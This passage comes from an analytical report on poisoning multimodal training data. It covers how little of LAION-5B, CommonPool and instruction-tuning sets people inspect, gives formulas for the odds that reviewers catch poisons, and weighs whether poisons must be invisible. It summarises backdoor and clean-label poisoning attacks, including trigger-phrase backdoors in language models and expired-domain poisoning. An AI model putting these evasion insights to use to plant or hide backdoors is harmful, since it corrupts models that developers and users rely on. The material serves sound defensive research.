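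A specialist auditor might well do better than the students, particularly one who already suspects a source. The auditor could enlarge the images, compare the same patch of sky across many of them, and spend a minute on each instead of the students' three seconds. The students' rates may therefore underestimate how well a determined inspection would detect changes of around 8 levels. Extra time would probably help much less with changes of 1 level, or with poisons planted while an image is being generated, because even briefed participants found almost no sign of them.

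## How much of a training dataset does anyone look at?

Judging by the audits that give figures, people seem to have looked at about one image in a million in the largest web datasets. Software selected the images for these datasets, and auditors mostly looked at ones that a search or a program had singled out. For instruction-tuning sets, people check anywhere from every item to a sample of 1% or less, and they usually check the text. The detection rates measured on students and volunteers therefore apply to only a small part of what developers train on.

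The main obstacle to inspecting a whole dataset is its size. One person would need about 1,200 working years to go through LAION-5B's 5.85 billion image-text pairs at 1.5 seconds per picture, which is about the pace of crowd workers answering a yes-or-no question.

### How software selects web images

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built the LAION-5B dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program picked out images that came with alt-text, and about 300 small rented computers downloaded them, each working through 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. The software discarded image-text pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with redundant, very large or possibly malicious files.

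Schuhmann and colleagues then made the largest cut using CLIP, which turns the picture and the text in each pair into lists of numbers. They scored each pair by the cosine similarity of its two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. They dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs that scored below 0.26, which removed about 90% of 50 billion images.

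This filter removes images whose captions fit poorly, so a correctly captioned photograph of Joe Biden would normally pass. A poisoned version might score lower, because the pixel changes could also push this encoder's numbers towards those for Donald Trump. But it could still score above the cut-off, because a caption such as "the president at a podium" fits both men.

People played a small part in building LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues looked at a random sample of image-text pairs whose language the software couldn't identify, and found that many showed products or places. Classifiers scored the images for pornography and other disturbing content, but the team generally tagged flagged images instead of deleting them. They called the dataset "not a finished data product" and recommended it only for academic research.

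In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) used a similar method to build CommonPool, a collection more than twice as large. The table shows roughly how many pairs remained after each step.

| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Collect links to images with alt-text and remove repeats | 88 billion |
| Choose links to download | 40 billion |
| Download the images | 16.8 billion |
| Remove sexual, obscene or threatening material with classifiers | 13.6 billion |
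| Remove near-copies of images used in standard tests | 13.1 billion |
| Select at random for release | 12.8 billion |

None of these steps required anyone to look at each picture. Gadre and colleagues checked their image classifier by comparing it with a commercial one from Google. They left further selection to the dataset's users. Their own best selection, DataComp-1B, contains 1.4 billion image-text pairs.

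Removing duplicates from a dataset could discard a clean picture and keep its poisoned copy. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) cut 2.9 billion pairs down to 103.8 million for training image generators. One of their tools was a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint computed from a picture's coarse pattern of light and dark. Resizing, compressing or adding fine grain to a picture barely changes this fingerprint, so the software would probably treat a poisoned picture and its clean original as copies. A second tool found copies that someone had cropped or flipped. From each group of near-copies it found, they kept the picture with the highest resolution and the best score from a program that rates how attractive pictures are, and neither measure concerns tampering.

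Gadre and colleagues took one precaution against poisoning. CommonPool is a list of web addresses from which each user downloads the images, so whoever controls an address can replace the image there. They therefore published a cryptographic hash for each image, a fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Users can compare hashes and discard any image that has been replaced. But an image that was already poisoned when its hash was computed will still pass this check.

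### What auditors of web datasets looked at

The best-known audits of these collections looked for harmful or private content. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, examined LAION-400M, a set of 414 million image-text pairs that preceded LAION-5B. They typed ordinary words such as "Asian" and "aunty" into the dataset's public search page and got many pornographic pictures.

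They also searched all the captions by keyword. Of the 37,769 pairs with "Latina" in the caption, 28% also had one of seven terms associated with pornography or sexual violence in the caption or web address. LAION's software had labelled only 918 of these 10,658 pairs as unsafe. Some of the terms, such as "hot", also appear in innocent captions, so some of the unlabelled pairs may have been safe.

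The search page compared CLIP's embedding of a query with its embeddings of the pictures. A poisoned photograph of Biden could therefore appear in the results for Trump if its pixel changes affected the version of CLIP that the page used. An auditor looking for pornography would probably mistake the photograph for a search error.

*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) used a hate-speech classifier to audit 16 million captions, many more than a person could read, but did not examine the images. The captions came from LAION-400M and the English part of LAION-5B, with 100,000 taken from each of the 160 files that make up the two datasets. The rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset.

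Auditors searching for child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B deliberately avoided viewing the images. Most US institutions are not legally allowed to view such images, even to verify them, according to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, found the material using hashes, classifiers and searches for images with similar numerical representations. One tool was PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash that can recognise a known image in a slightly different copy.

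The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* summarises an audit that found 1,008 links to confirmed or likely abuse images. The researchers reported matches to a US child-protection body, and a Canadian one confirmed them where possible. The audit could find known images because child-protection organisations had already recorded their fingerprints, but a newly made poisoned image would have no fingerprint on record.

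For *Australia* (2024), Human Rights Watch reviewed fewer than 0.0001% of LAION-5B's images and captions. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, puts the sample at 5,850 links. Human Rights Watch found 190 photographs of identifiable Australian children, including one of two boys, aged 3 and 4, in front of a mural, with a caption that gave their full names and their preschool. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the dataset, objected that the sample was very small and handpicked. The sample is therefore a poor basis for estimating the total number of such photographs, but it does show that the dataset contained at least 190.

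In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) combined software and human review more systematically. In April 2025 they downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool, a random 0.1% sample containing 12.8 million image-caption pairs. They used software to extract text from the images and search both that text and the captions for names, card numbers and other personal data. The software made many mistakes, so people checked the images it had flagged.

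In the search for résumés, people viewed 3,634 flagged images and judged that 805 showed legible documents that weren't obviously fake. They matched 168 of these to someone's online profile or to news coverage, which suggests the full collection contains at least 136,000 such résumés. To test CommonPool's face blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none, and people confirmed a human face in 854 of them. From this, they estimate that the blurring misses faces in at least 100 million images.

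They also viewed 315 images from websites aimed at children. Together, the three searches involved about 5,400 images, or one in every 2.4 million in CommonPool. Human Rights Watch reviewed a similar number, even though one audit used a handpicked sample and the other used software to process millions of images.

By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in this audit's sample no longer worked, so the dataset it examined differed somewhat from the one earlier users had downloaded. Some images that developers had used for training in 2023 were no longer available for anyone to check.

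### What changed after the audits

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on December 19, 2023, the day it learned of Thiel's findings, and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on August 30, 2024. LAION (2024) reports comparing the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and a further list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links without anyone opening them. Many of the links were probably dead by then.

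LAION could make this comparison because it had computed hashes for its images in early 2023, after researchers warned that an attacker could poison the dataset by replacing the pictures behind the links. The hashes later helped LAION remove abuse material. LAION also concluded that current filters alone can't reliably keep such material out of web datasets, and urged other dataset builders to use lists from expert organisations.

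Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to photographs of children. LAION inspected them and confirmed private information in only some, but removed every link that matched the list. In *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse*, Human Rights Watch confirms that the new version of the dataset no longer includes the photographs it reported, which showed 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children. It notes that it could do this work only because the dataset was public, and that AI companies' private datasets go unexamined.

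The cleaned version of LAION has also improved later datasets. Aubin and colleagues kept only the LAION images that also appear in the cleaned version's stricter release, which removed 1.29 million images from their pool. As a final safety check, they looked at the 100 images whose numerical representations were closest to those of a small set of sexual images, and found nothing harmful.

### Instruction-tuning sets often reuse old pictures

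People can inspect a much larger share of an instruction-tuning set because these sets are small. The developers of MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model, had it describe 5,000 images taken at random from a web dataset. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) reports that they then refined the descriptions by hand, removing redundant words and sentences that ChatGPT had missed. Only about 3,500 image-description pairs met their standard. *MiniGPT-4* (2023) reports that training on the finished set took about seven minutes.

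Xu and colleagues later added their poisoned examples to this dataset. Its makers had checked it by hand, but they did so to edit the descriptions.

Larger sets often combine old pictures with new, machine-written text. For the first LLaVA set, researchers gave GPT-4 the captions and bounding-box coordinates of COCO images, and it wrote questions and answers without receiving the pictures. *A Survey of Multimodal Large Language Model from A Data-centric Perspective* (2024) describes a similar safety set, VLSafe, for which GPT-3.5 Turbo helped create and filter 5,874 samples based on COCO. Annotators had looked closely at COCO's pictures years earlier to trace the objects in them, and nobody needed to look at them again when the new text was written.

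*Does the Question Really Matter?* (2026) gives two more examples of reuse. The Cauldron combines 50 existing datasets. Vision-Flan draws 186,000 samples from public academic datasets and covers 187 tasks, and experts wrote the instructions for each task. Each set of instructions applies to about 1,000 samples, so an expert could write and check it without opening most of the images.

FineVision has 17 million images, far fewer than a web-scale corpus. A person spending 1.5 seconds on each would finish in about three and a half working years, so a team could look at all of them. Wiedmann and colleagues instead used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to analyse the format of each source and help write the conversion scripts. People reviewed every script but only a sample of the results. Wiedmann and colleagues also kept the exchanges that their AI judges had scored low, because a broad set produced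 better models than a heavily filtered one. Users can treat a low score as a sign that something may be wrong with the exchange.

For *VRSBench* (2024), people checked all the text that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, had written for roughly 30,000 aerial and satellite images. They spent about two minutes on each image, or 1,004 hours in total, at a cost of $6,200. At the same rate of $0.21 per image, checking FineVision would cost about $3.6 million, which a large developer could afford, and checking LAION-5B would cost about $1.2 billion. But the checkers were reviewing the text, with instructions to remove uncertain details, make sure each description picked out a single object, and delete questions that gave away their own answers.

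PixMo, a group of datasets behind the open Molmo models, relied more on people. For its main captioning set, people described pictures aloud, and a language model turned the transcripts into captions. According to *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), the set has 712,000 images and 1.3 million transcripts, so more than one person described many of the pictures. The captions average 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO. Speaking that many words takes more than a minute at a normal pace, and the speaker has to keep finding new details to mention. Of the routine work described here, describing pictures aloud gives a person the best chance of noticing a strange texture in passing. Even so, four of PixMo's seven datasets are synthetic.

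### What the newest sets report

In many datasets published in 2026, a model checks every item and people check a sample. Examples include *Beyond Entity Recognition*, which has questions that require encyclopaedic knowledge; *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices*, on operating appliances; *InsightVQA*, on emotions; *TSHA*, on safety hazards; *LA4VLA*, which provides short video segments for training robots; and *Knowing What Not to Answer*, on questions that a model should decline.

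| Set | What people checked | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Entity Recognition* | 900 of the final 30,000 samples | Whether an expert reached the same answer |
| *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* | 10% of items at each stage, then 1% of the finished set | Vision, logic and fit with the instruction |
| *InsightVQA* | 6,400 images and 7,200 annotations | Emotion labels, answers and reasoning |
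| *TSHA* | A 10% sample | Whether visible evidence supported the answer |
| *LA4VLA* | Segments proposed by a model, before inclusion | Start and end points, labels and instructions |
| *Knowing What Not to Answer* | All test samples | Whether the answer was correct and fitted the image |

Some of these datasets are mainly test sets, which may make human checking look more common than it is for training data. In *Knowing What Not to Answer*, software filtered every sample, but people fully checked only the test samples. Developers have good reason to focus human checking on test data, because a wrong answer there distorts every score that depends on it, while a few wrong answers in training data may do little harm. However, this leaves less human checking for the training data, which is what poisoners target.

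*TSHA* comes closest to inspecting the pictures themselves. Two auditors checked a 10% sample of its AI-generated images for physical plausibility, and passed 98.5% and 99% of them. Someone looking for impossible shadows or melted objects has to study surfaces and lighting, so they might also notice grain. They could still pass the picture, though, because grain doesn't make a scene physically impossible.

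Reviewers can differ even on content. When the same project's two auditors checked whether the answers were right, one found faults in 1.10% of the sample and the other in 4.26%.

Average scores can hide disagreements between people and models about individual items. For the appliance set, human experts gave an average score of 1.943 out of 2, and two AI models gave 1.947 and 1.978. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* treats this as strong agreement. But when nearly every item scores 2, the averages will be close even if people and models give low scores to different items.

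### Preference data

People probably look at a larger share of the pictures in human-labelled preference data, because judging two answers about a picture usually means checking them against it. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents 120,000 human-annotated comparisons. Earlier human-labelled sets were much smaller, with 10,000 samples in LLaVA-RLHF and 5,700 in RLHF-V, according to *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023).

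RLHF-V's annotators corrected the individual parts of a model's answer that described things not in the picture. This requires looking back at the image repeatedly, perhaps to count the chairs or find a cup. It takes more looking than choosing the better of two short answers, but the annotator is still looking for objects.

Models have begun to do this work too. The same survey describes Silkie, whose developers had GPT-4V judge the answers instead of people.

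### Models as annotators and checkers

Models have replaced human annotators most in captioning. Aubin and colleagues called human captions "prohibitively expensive" for hundreds of millions of images and had several models write new ones. Captioning took about 79% of the project's 175,000 hours of processor time. People voted on sample captions to help validate the choice of models, but nobody could have read all the captions the models then wrote.

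*FineGen* (2026) uses models to check captions as well as write them. One model describes the image and another looks for errors. If it finds any, a third corrects the text, and the process repeats until the description passes. *SafeVision* (2025) describes a set of harmful images, drawn partly from LAION, for training a content filter. The set includes an image only if four vision-language models all agreed that it belonged to the intended category.

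Such models receive the picture's pixels, so a poison might affect their output even if a person wouldn't notice it. If the pixel changes in the altered photograph of Biden fool the captioning model, it may write a caption about Trump. The caption then matches the encoder's Trump-like numbers, and training on the pair no longer makes the next model confuse the two men. If the changes don't fool the captioning model, it writes an accurate caption about Biden, and the poison stays in the dataset.

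A model that checks existing captions would behave similarly. If the changes to the image fool it, it may reject the correct caption and remove the poison. A more robust checker would recognize Biden and approve the pair. This is an inference from how the attack works, not an experimental result, but it suggests that better automatic caption checking could leave more clean-label poisons in the dataset.

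### Has anyone seen the picture itself?

A single training mix can contain pictures that nobody has seen, some that people saw years ago, and some that people examined specifically for training. The mix described in *Molmo2* (2026) includes 120,000 charts and 800,000 pictures for teaching a model to read clocks, all generated by software. It also has 280,000 images from a LLaVA mix, 130,000 from an older set of counting questions called TallyQA, and about 710,000 with PixMo's spoken captions.

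Looking at all the generated clocks and charts would take a long time, and there is little reason to do it. Developers know where the images came from when they generate them with their own software, so an outsider has few opportunities to alter them. Pictures from the web that the developers haven't seen carry more risk. Somebody presumably saw each photograph before posting it, but that is little protection because the person may have been the attacker.

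People may have looked carefully at the original images in older academic datasets, as COCO's annotators did, but developers often download a later copy, which may differ. Wiedmann and colleagues found three variants of AI2D, a dataset of diagrams, in common circulation and merged them. Someone who repackages a dataset can resize or recompress its images for legitimate reasons, or alter them maliciously. All of these changes produce a different cryptographic hash, so a mismatch with the original doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the image.

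PixMo's captioned pictures come closest to having been seen by people in the form used for training, though the model's preprocessor still resizes them. CommonPool's download script alters pictures more, since by default it blurs any faces it detects. Whether such changes matter depends on the poison, but it always matters whether the poisoning happened before or after people described the pictures. If a picture was already poisoned when PixMo's speakers described it, at least one person looked at the altered version for about a minute. The speakers will have described only the clean original if someone poisons a copy of the finished dataset.

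## What are the odds of catching a poison by eye, and does a poison need to be invisible?

A reviewer who has been warned about poisoning and looks at every image in a set of a few thousand will almost certainly flag at least one poison, but about nine in ten of the flags will be wrong. People can look at only a tiny part of a corpus of billions, and reviewing a random sample of a few thousand images will usually catch no poisons. Researchers disagree about whether attackers need to hide their poisons. The answer depends mainly on the size of the dataset and on what its reviewers are checking.

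### Two formulas

Suppose a reviewer draws *n* images at random from a dataset and flags the ones that look tampered with. The chance of at least one correct flag is:

1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

Here *p* is the prevalence (the share of images that are poisons) and *s* is the detection rate (the share of poisons that the reviewer flags). The chance that a given image is a poison and the reviewer flags it is *ps*. The chance of catching no poisons in *n* images is therefore (1 − *ps*)ⁿ, and the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

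A single correct flag can be enough to stop an attack. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), which concerns models that predict numbers, points out that a developer who detects poisoning may discard the whole training set. But the developer first has to know that the flag is correct, and reviewers flag clean images too. The share of flags that are right is:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

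Here *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that the reviewer flags. The numerator is the share of reviewed images that are flagged correctly, and the denominator is the share that are flagged at all.

The examples that follow assume a detection rate of 49%, a false-alarm rate of 5.5% and 3.3 seconds per image. These figures come from the Kansas students, who knew that some pictures had been altered. Nobody has measured them for people reviewing a real training set. The two rates also cover different sets of images. Liu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over six datasets, but 5.5% is the upper limit they reported for false alarms on ImageNet's photographs. Students found noise harder to see in those photographs, so the detection rate for photographs may be lower than 49%.

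### A set of 3,550 images

Xu and colleagues' attack on the two politicians succeeded more than 95% of the time with about 50 poisons among 3,550 images, or 1.4% of the set. One person could review the whole set in about 3.3 hours. At the assumed rates, that person would flag about 25 of the 50 poisons and 193 of the 3,500 clean images, so 11% of the roughly 217 flags would be correct.

A reviewer who looked at the whole set would almost certainly flag at least one poisoned image correctly, so they wouldn't need to see all of it. Reviewing a random sample of 100 images takes five and a half minutes and gives a 50% chance of at least one correct flag. A sample of about 430 takes 24 minutes and gives a 95% chance.

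For changes that are harder to see, a more realistic detection rate is 18%, the students' rate for WaNet, the attack that bends the picture. A full review would then produce about 200 flags, of which 9, or fewer than one in twenty, would be correct. The chance of at least one correct flag would still be above 99.9%, but a 95% chance would now take a sample of about 1,200 images and just over an hour.

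These near-certainties depend on the first formula's simplifying assumption that every poison is a separate chance to notice something. But poisons made by the same method tend to look alike, so a reviewer who misses one may miss them all. Suppose half of all reviewers have screens good enough to spot 98% of the poisons, and the other half can't see any. The average detection rate is still 49%, but a lone reviewer has only about a 50% chance of correctly flagging a poison, however many images they look at.

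The reviewer also has to follow up on the 217 flagged images. Spending another minute on each would take 3.6 hours, roughly doubling the work, and the reviewer might still be unable to tell whether faint grain came from an attacker or a cheap camera.

The developer could instead discard every flagged image without finding out which are poisons. This would remove only 6% of the set, but about 25 poisons would remain. Xu and colleagues' attack succeeded more than 60% of the time with about 30 poisons, so 25 might still do considerable harm. At a detection rate of 18%, about 41 would remain and the review would achieve little. An attacker who expected such a review could also add more poisons to compensate.

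### A corpus of billions

One person spending 3.3 seconds on each of the 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B would need about 2,700 years at 2,000 working hours a year, so people can realistically look only at a sample.

Suppose one image in 10,000 is a poison and a reviewer checks 5,000 images, which takes about four and a half hours. The reviewer has about a 22% chance of correctly flagging at least one poison, but would also flag about 275 clean images. On average, about one flag in 1,100 would be right.

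About 61% of samples of this size contain no poison, so even a reviewer who never missed a poisoned image would have only a 39% chance of finding one.

A prevalence of one in 10,000 is also high for a corpus this large, since it would mean 585,000 poisons. Attackers may need far fewer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes training text models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The larger models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisons mattered much more than their share of the data.

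Carlini and Terzis (2021) found something similar for models like CLIP in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. Their attack worked about equally well on datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs when they used 300 poisons. With 75 poisons, it weakened only on the datasets of 2 million and 3 million pairs.

If an attack needs a fixed number of poisons, their prevalence falls as the dataset grows, and reviewers have to inspect the same share of the images to have the same chance of catching one. For a 95% chance of flagging at least one poison, that share is roughly 3 divided by the number of poisons a full review would be expected to flag. With 300 poisons and a detection rate of 49%, a full review would flag 147, so reviewers need to see about 2% of the images. The table shows how much work this involves.

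| Images in the set | Images to review for a 95% chance | Time for one person | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 56 minutes | 56 |
| 3 million | 61,000 | 56 hours | 3,400 |
| 5.85 billion | 119 million | 55 working years | 6.6 million |

The last row assumes that 300 poisons would still be enough in a set about 390 times larger than any Carlini and Terzis tested, which may not be true. Their poisons also had a visible patch, which a forewarned reviewer would probably spot more than 49% of the time. Even so, one person can't do in a web-scale corpus a task that takes an hour in a small set.

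### Which results survive other rates?

The next table repeats the calculation for the set of 3,550 images with different detection and false-alarm rates.

| Case | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' rates for faint noise | 49% | 5.5% | 25 | 193 | 11% |
| Changes that are hard to see | 18% | 5.5% | 9 | 193 | 4% |
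| Changes that are easy to see | 80% | 5.5% | 40 | 193 | 17% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of image | 49% | 12.5% | 25 | 438 | 5% |
| A more cautious reviewer | 23% | 1% | 11 | 35 | 25% |

The last case allows for the low-prevalence effect. It uses the earlier model of suspicion scores, in which ordinary pictures average 0 and the students' rates imply that altered pictures average about 1.6. If the reviewer becomes cautious enough to flag only 1% of clean pictures, the model predicts that they will flag only 23% of the poisons. They miss more poisons, but a quarter of the pictures they flag are now poisoned.

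In every case, most flags are wrong. For half of them to be right, a reviewer who catches 49% of the poisons would have to flag fewer than 0.7% of clean images. Even one who catches every poison would have to flag fewer than about 1.4%.

The chance of at least one correct flag also doesn't depend much on the rates. If the detection rate is above about 6% and the reviewer's chances of spotting each poison are independent, a full review of the small set gives at least a 95% chance of one.

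People who aren't looking for tampering may fall well below that. If they flagged only 1% of the poisons, a full review of the small set would have about a 40% chance of flagging at least one. The encouraging result for small sets may therefore depend on warning the reviewers.

The discouraging result for web-scale datasets hardly depends on how fast or how accurately people review images. At one second per image, a full review of LAION-5B would still take more than 800 working years, and perfect detection would less than double the chance of catching a poison in a random sample of 5,000 images.

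### The argument that poisons needn't be hidden

An attacker gains little by making a change invisible if nobody inspects the images. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made a similar argument about images shown to trained models in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Many researchers were studying changes too small for a person to see and describing them as a security threat. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

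Researchers had proposed subtle alterations to a stop sign that would make a self-driving car miss it, but an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. In other cases, such as spam or pirated video, attackers already make large, obvious changes because the people who see the result either don't mind or can't prevent it.

Gilmer and colleagues treat training-set poisoning as a separate problem, so their conclusion doesn't automatically apply to it. But they also contrast "indistinguishable" changes, which have to pass a comparison with the original, with "non-suspicious" pictures, which only have to look real. Dataset reviewers rarely have the original, so a poison usually only needs to look real, as the filtered photographs in the Kansas study usually did.

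Carlini and Terzis took the argument further for web data, observing that developers train on it without any human review. They paired a chosen picture with captions that didn't match it, such as captions about basketball, so that the model would learn to put that picture in the wrong class. With three such pairs among 3 million, the attack succeeded in 40% of the models they trained. A second attack, meant to make the model misclassify any picture with a small patch, needed 300 poisons, or 0.01% of the set, and succeeded about half the time.

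Carlini and Terzis report that earlier clean-label backdoor attacks on image classifiers needed to poison about 1% of the training data on average. The comparison is loose because the models and aims differed, but it suggests that attackers may have to poison more data if they keep the labels consistent with the images. Carlini and Terzis also reject manual review of the whole dataset as a defence, because it would remove the advantage of using uncurated data.

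### How much an outsider could change

Carlini and Terzis assumed that an attacker could get poisons into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether that was realistic. Many web-scale datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and some of the domains have since expired. Whoever buys an expired domain controls the pictures that later users of the dataset download from it, while the captions stay the same.

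The researchers estimated that for $60 a year or less, someone could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied, which is the one-in-10,000 prevalence used above. For $1,000, the share rose to at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or about 200,000 images. Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads of these datasets that an attacker could have poisoned.

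An attacker might need only a small part of that. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing ones whose captions already suited the attack, then trained a model on it. The model put a particular picture in the class they had chosen 60% of the time. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as sexual or otherwise unsuitable, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. They did not change any images on the live web.

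The 1,000 replaced images made up about one in every 408,000. If an auditor checked 5,000 images at random, the sample would have a 1.2% chance of containing even one of them. With a detection rate of 49%, the chance that the auditor would correctly flag one would be 0.6%. Making the poisons invisible would therefore reduce the attacker's risk from this audit by about one percentage point at most.

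A larger audit would be more likely to catch a poison, but its results would be much harder to use. Reviewers would have to look at about 2.5 million images for a 95% chance of one correct flag. That would take 2,300 hours, or about six weeks for a team of ten. They would also flag about 137,000 clean images, and they couldn't tell which flag was correct by looking at the screen.

A poison also doesn't need to be invisible if the attacker replaces a picture after the dataset's makers have checked it, because they saw only the original. Comparing file hashes would reveal the replacement, and six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after the researchers contacted their maintainers.

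Web images change so often that a replaced picture is not very suspicious in itself. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's pictures had changed since its release, judging by their CLIP embeddings. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed both their owner and their pictures, and examined a few thousand of the domains with altered images by hand. They found no sign of an attack. In a smaller dataset, the one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to someone showing advertisements. At the time of the study, they knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset.

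### The argument that labels have to match

In smaller datasets, people and software check the labels, and obvious errors can give an attack away. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) demonstrated this with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes. The standard attack at the time added a small pattern to pictures of various things and labelled them all as one class, such as "bird", so that the model learned to answer "bird" whenever the pattern appeared. Anyone who looked at the poisoned pictures would see frogs and lorries labelled as birds.

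Turner and colleagues put 100 such poisons into the set. They trained a simple classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean and used it to rank all 50,000 images by how badly their labels seemed to fit. They looked through the top 300 and found about 20 poisons with clearly wrong labels.

A random sample of 300 would have contained 0.6 poisons on average, so the ranking made poisons about 33 times as common. At 3.3 seconds per image, a person could check all 300 in less than 17 minutes. This weakens the argument that nobody inspects large datasets, because people only need to look at the images that software selects. But wrong labels stand out in CIFAR-10 because its labels are mostly accurate. Web captions are often loose or irrelevant, so a similar ranking would probably bring up many harmless mismatches.

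Turner and colleagues concluded that attackers would need poisons whose labels look right. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, similarly describes mislabelled poisons as easy to expose with label checks, and clean-label poisons as plausible to annotators and far harder to detect.

Correct labels made the attack harder. When Turner and colleagues only added the pattern to correctly labelled pictures, the model could still recognise the birds without learning the pattern. Even when they poisoned a quarter of a class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. They had to alter the pictures further to make them hard for the model to classify. With that change, 75 poisons were enough to pass 50% success for half of the classes. A version with a fainter pattern needed about 300. Checking labels therefore has some value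 even if it never catches an attacker, because it forces attackers to use methods that need more poisons or more work.

For similar reasons, Xu and colleagues chose clean-label poisons for instruction-tuning data. The matching text took little effort because a language model wrote it. Altering each picture took an average of 86 seconds on one graphics card, so 50 poisons needed only about 70 minutes.

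### Matching the label is different from being invisible

Both sides of this dispute use "stealthy" for several properties. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) defines clean-label stealth by whether a person would give the example the same label. Collecting people's labels takes a lot of work, so researchers usually limit how visible the change is instead. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, describes stealthy poisons as statistically similar to clean data. A photograph of a whippet with obvious grain would meet the first definition, because people would still label it a whippet, but a reviewer looking for tampering would flag it.

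Turner and colleagues limited the changes to their poisoned images to a size at which every image they inspected still fitted its label. If the changes are spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, that limit allows a typical change of about 5 levels per pixel value, in addition to the pattern. Students caught about half of the images with noise of roughly that strength. Turner and colleagues suggest that human inspection "might be inherently ineffective" against such attacks, but they checked whether the labels looked right, not whether people could tell that someone had altered the pictures.

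In a small set, making the text match the image is worth an attacker's effort. MiniGPT-4's makers edited the descriptions in their set by hand, and someone doing that would have a good chance of noticing a description of Joe Biden beside a photograph of Donald Trump. Most of the other descriptions would fit their pictures, so a poisoned pair would be harder to miss than in a set full of innocent mismatches. Turner and colleagues and Xu and colleagues are therefore right that obvious mismatches are risky for an attacker in curated data.

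The case for invisible pixel changes is weaker and depends on who reviews the images. At the assumed rates, a forewarned person reviewing the set of 3,550 images would flag about 25 of the 50 poisons if they were visible, but only about 3, by chance, if they looked no different from clean images. If the only reviewer is editing captions, even fairly visible grain might pass. Few developers appear to have a forewarned person review their images, so attackers may have more freedom than a pixel-change budget of 8/255 suggests.

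Software, such as LAION-5B's CLIP filter, does most of the checking of web-scale data, and *The Alignment Illusion* notes that mismatched poisons are more likely to be detected and filtered out. Some of Carlini and Terzis's mismatched pairs might fail such a filter, although pictures replaced after the filtering would avoid it unless users ran the filter again. By contrast, the poisons in *Silent Branding Attack* scored about the same as the original images. To pass this kind of check, a poison needs an acceptable score, whether or not the picture would look strange to a person.

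Hiding a poison may also help the attacker later. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can be easier to deny and stay in use for longer. If users report that a model mistakes Trump for Biden, its developer will probably search the training data for photographs of Trump with captions about Biden. That search would quickly find mismatched pairs, but clean-label poisons would look like ordinary photographs of Biden. This advantage applies in a dataset of any size. Hiding a poison takes 86 seconds of computing per picture, so some attackers will probably think it worthwhile even if they expect nobody to look beforehand.

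## What would make human review catch more?

Reviewers would probably catch more poisons if they saw the files used for training, could compare them with the originals, and spent their time on images selected by software. The evidence is strongest for software selection, although its results depend heavily on the encoder it uses. Developers can also clean every file before training, have people inspect the finished model, or restrict who can contribute data.

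### Showing reviewers better copies

The display problem is the easiest to fix. Shrinking and compression can hide small changes, so a review tool should show the original file at full size next to the small version that the model's preprocessor produces. The original shows fine grain, and the small version shows which changes will reach the encoder. An uncompressed image 336 pixels square takes up about 340 kilobytes, so the model's versions of a 3,550-image set would total about 1.2 gigabytes. Full-size originals take more bandwidth to send, and reviewers need extra seconds to zoom in.

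The evidence that better copies help is indirect. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021) describes earlier research in which, at low resolution, people struggled to tell real faces from deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered pictures of people). Better copies also don't change what reviewers look for.

### Finding the original

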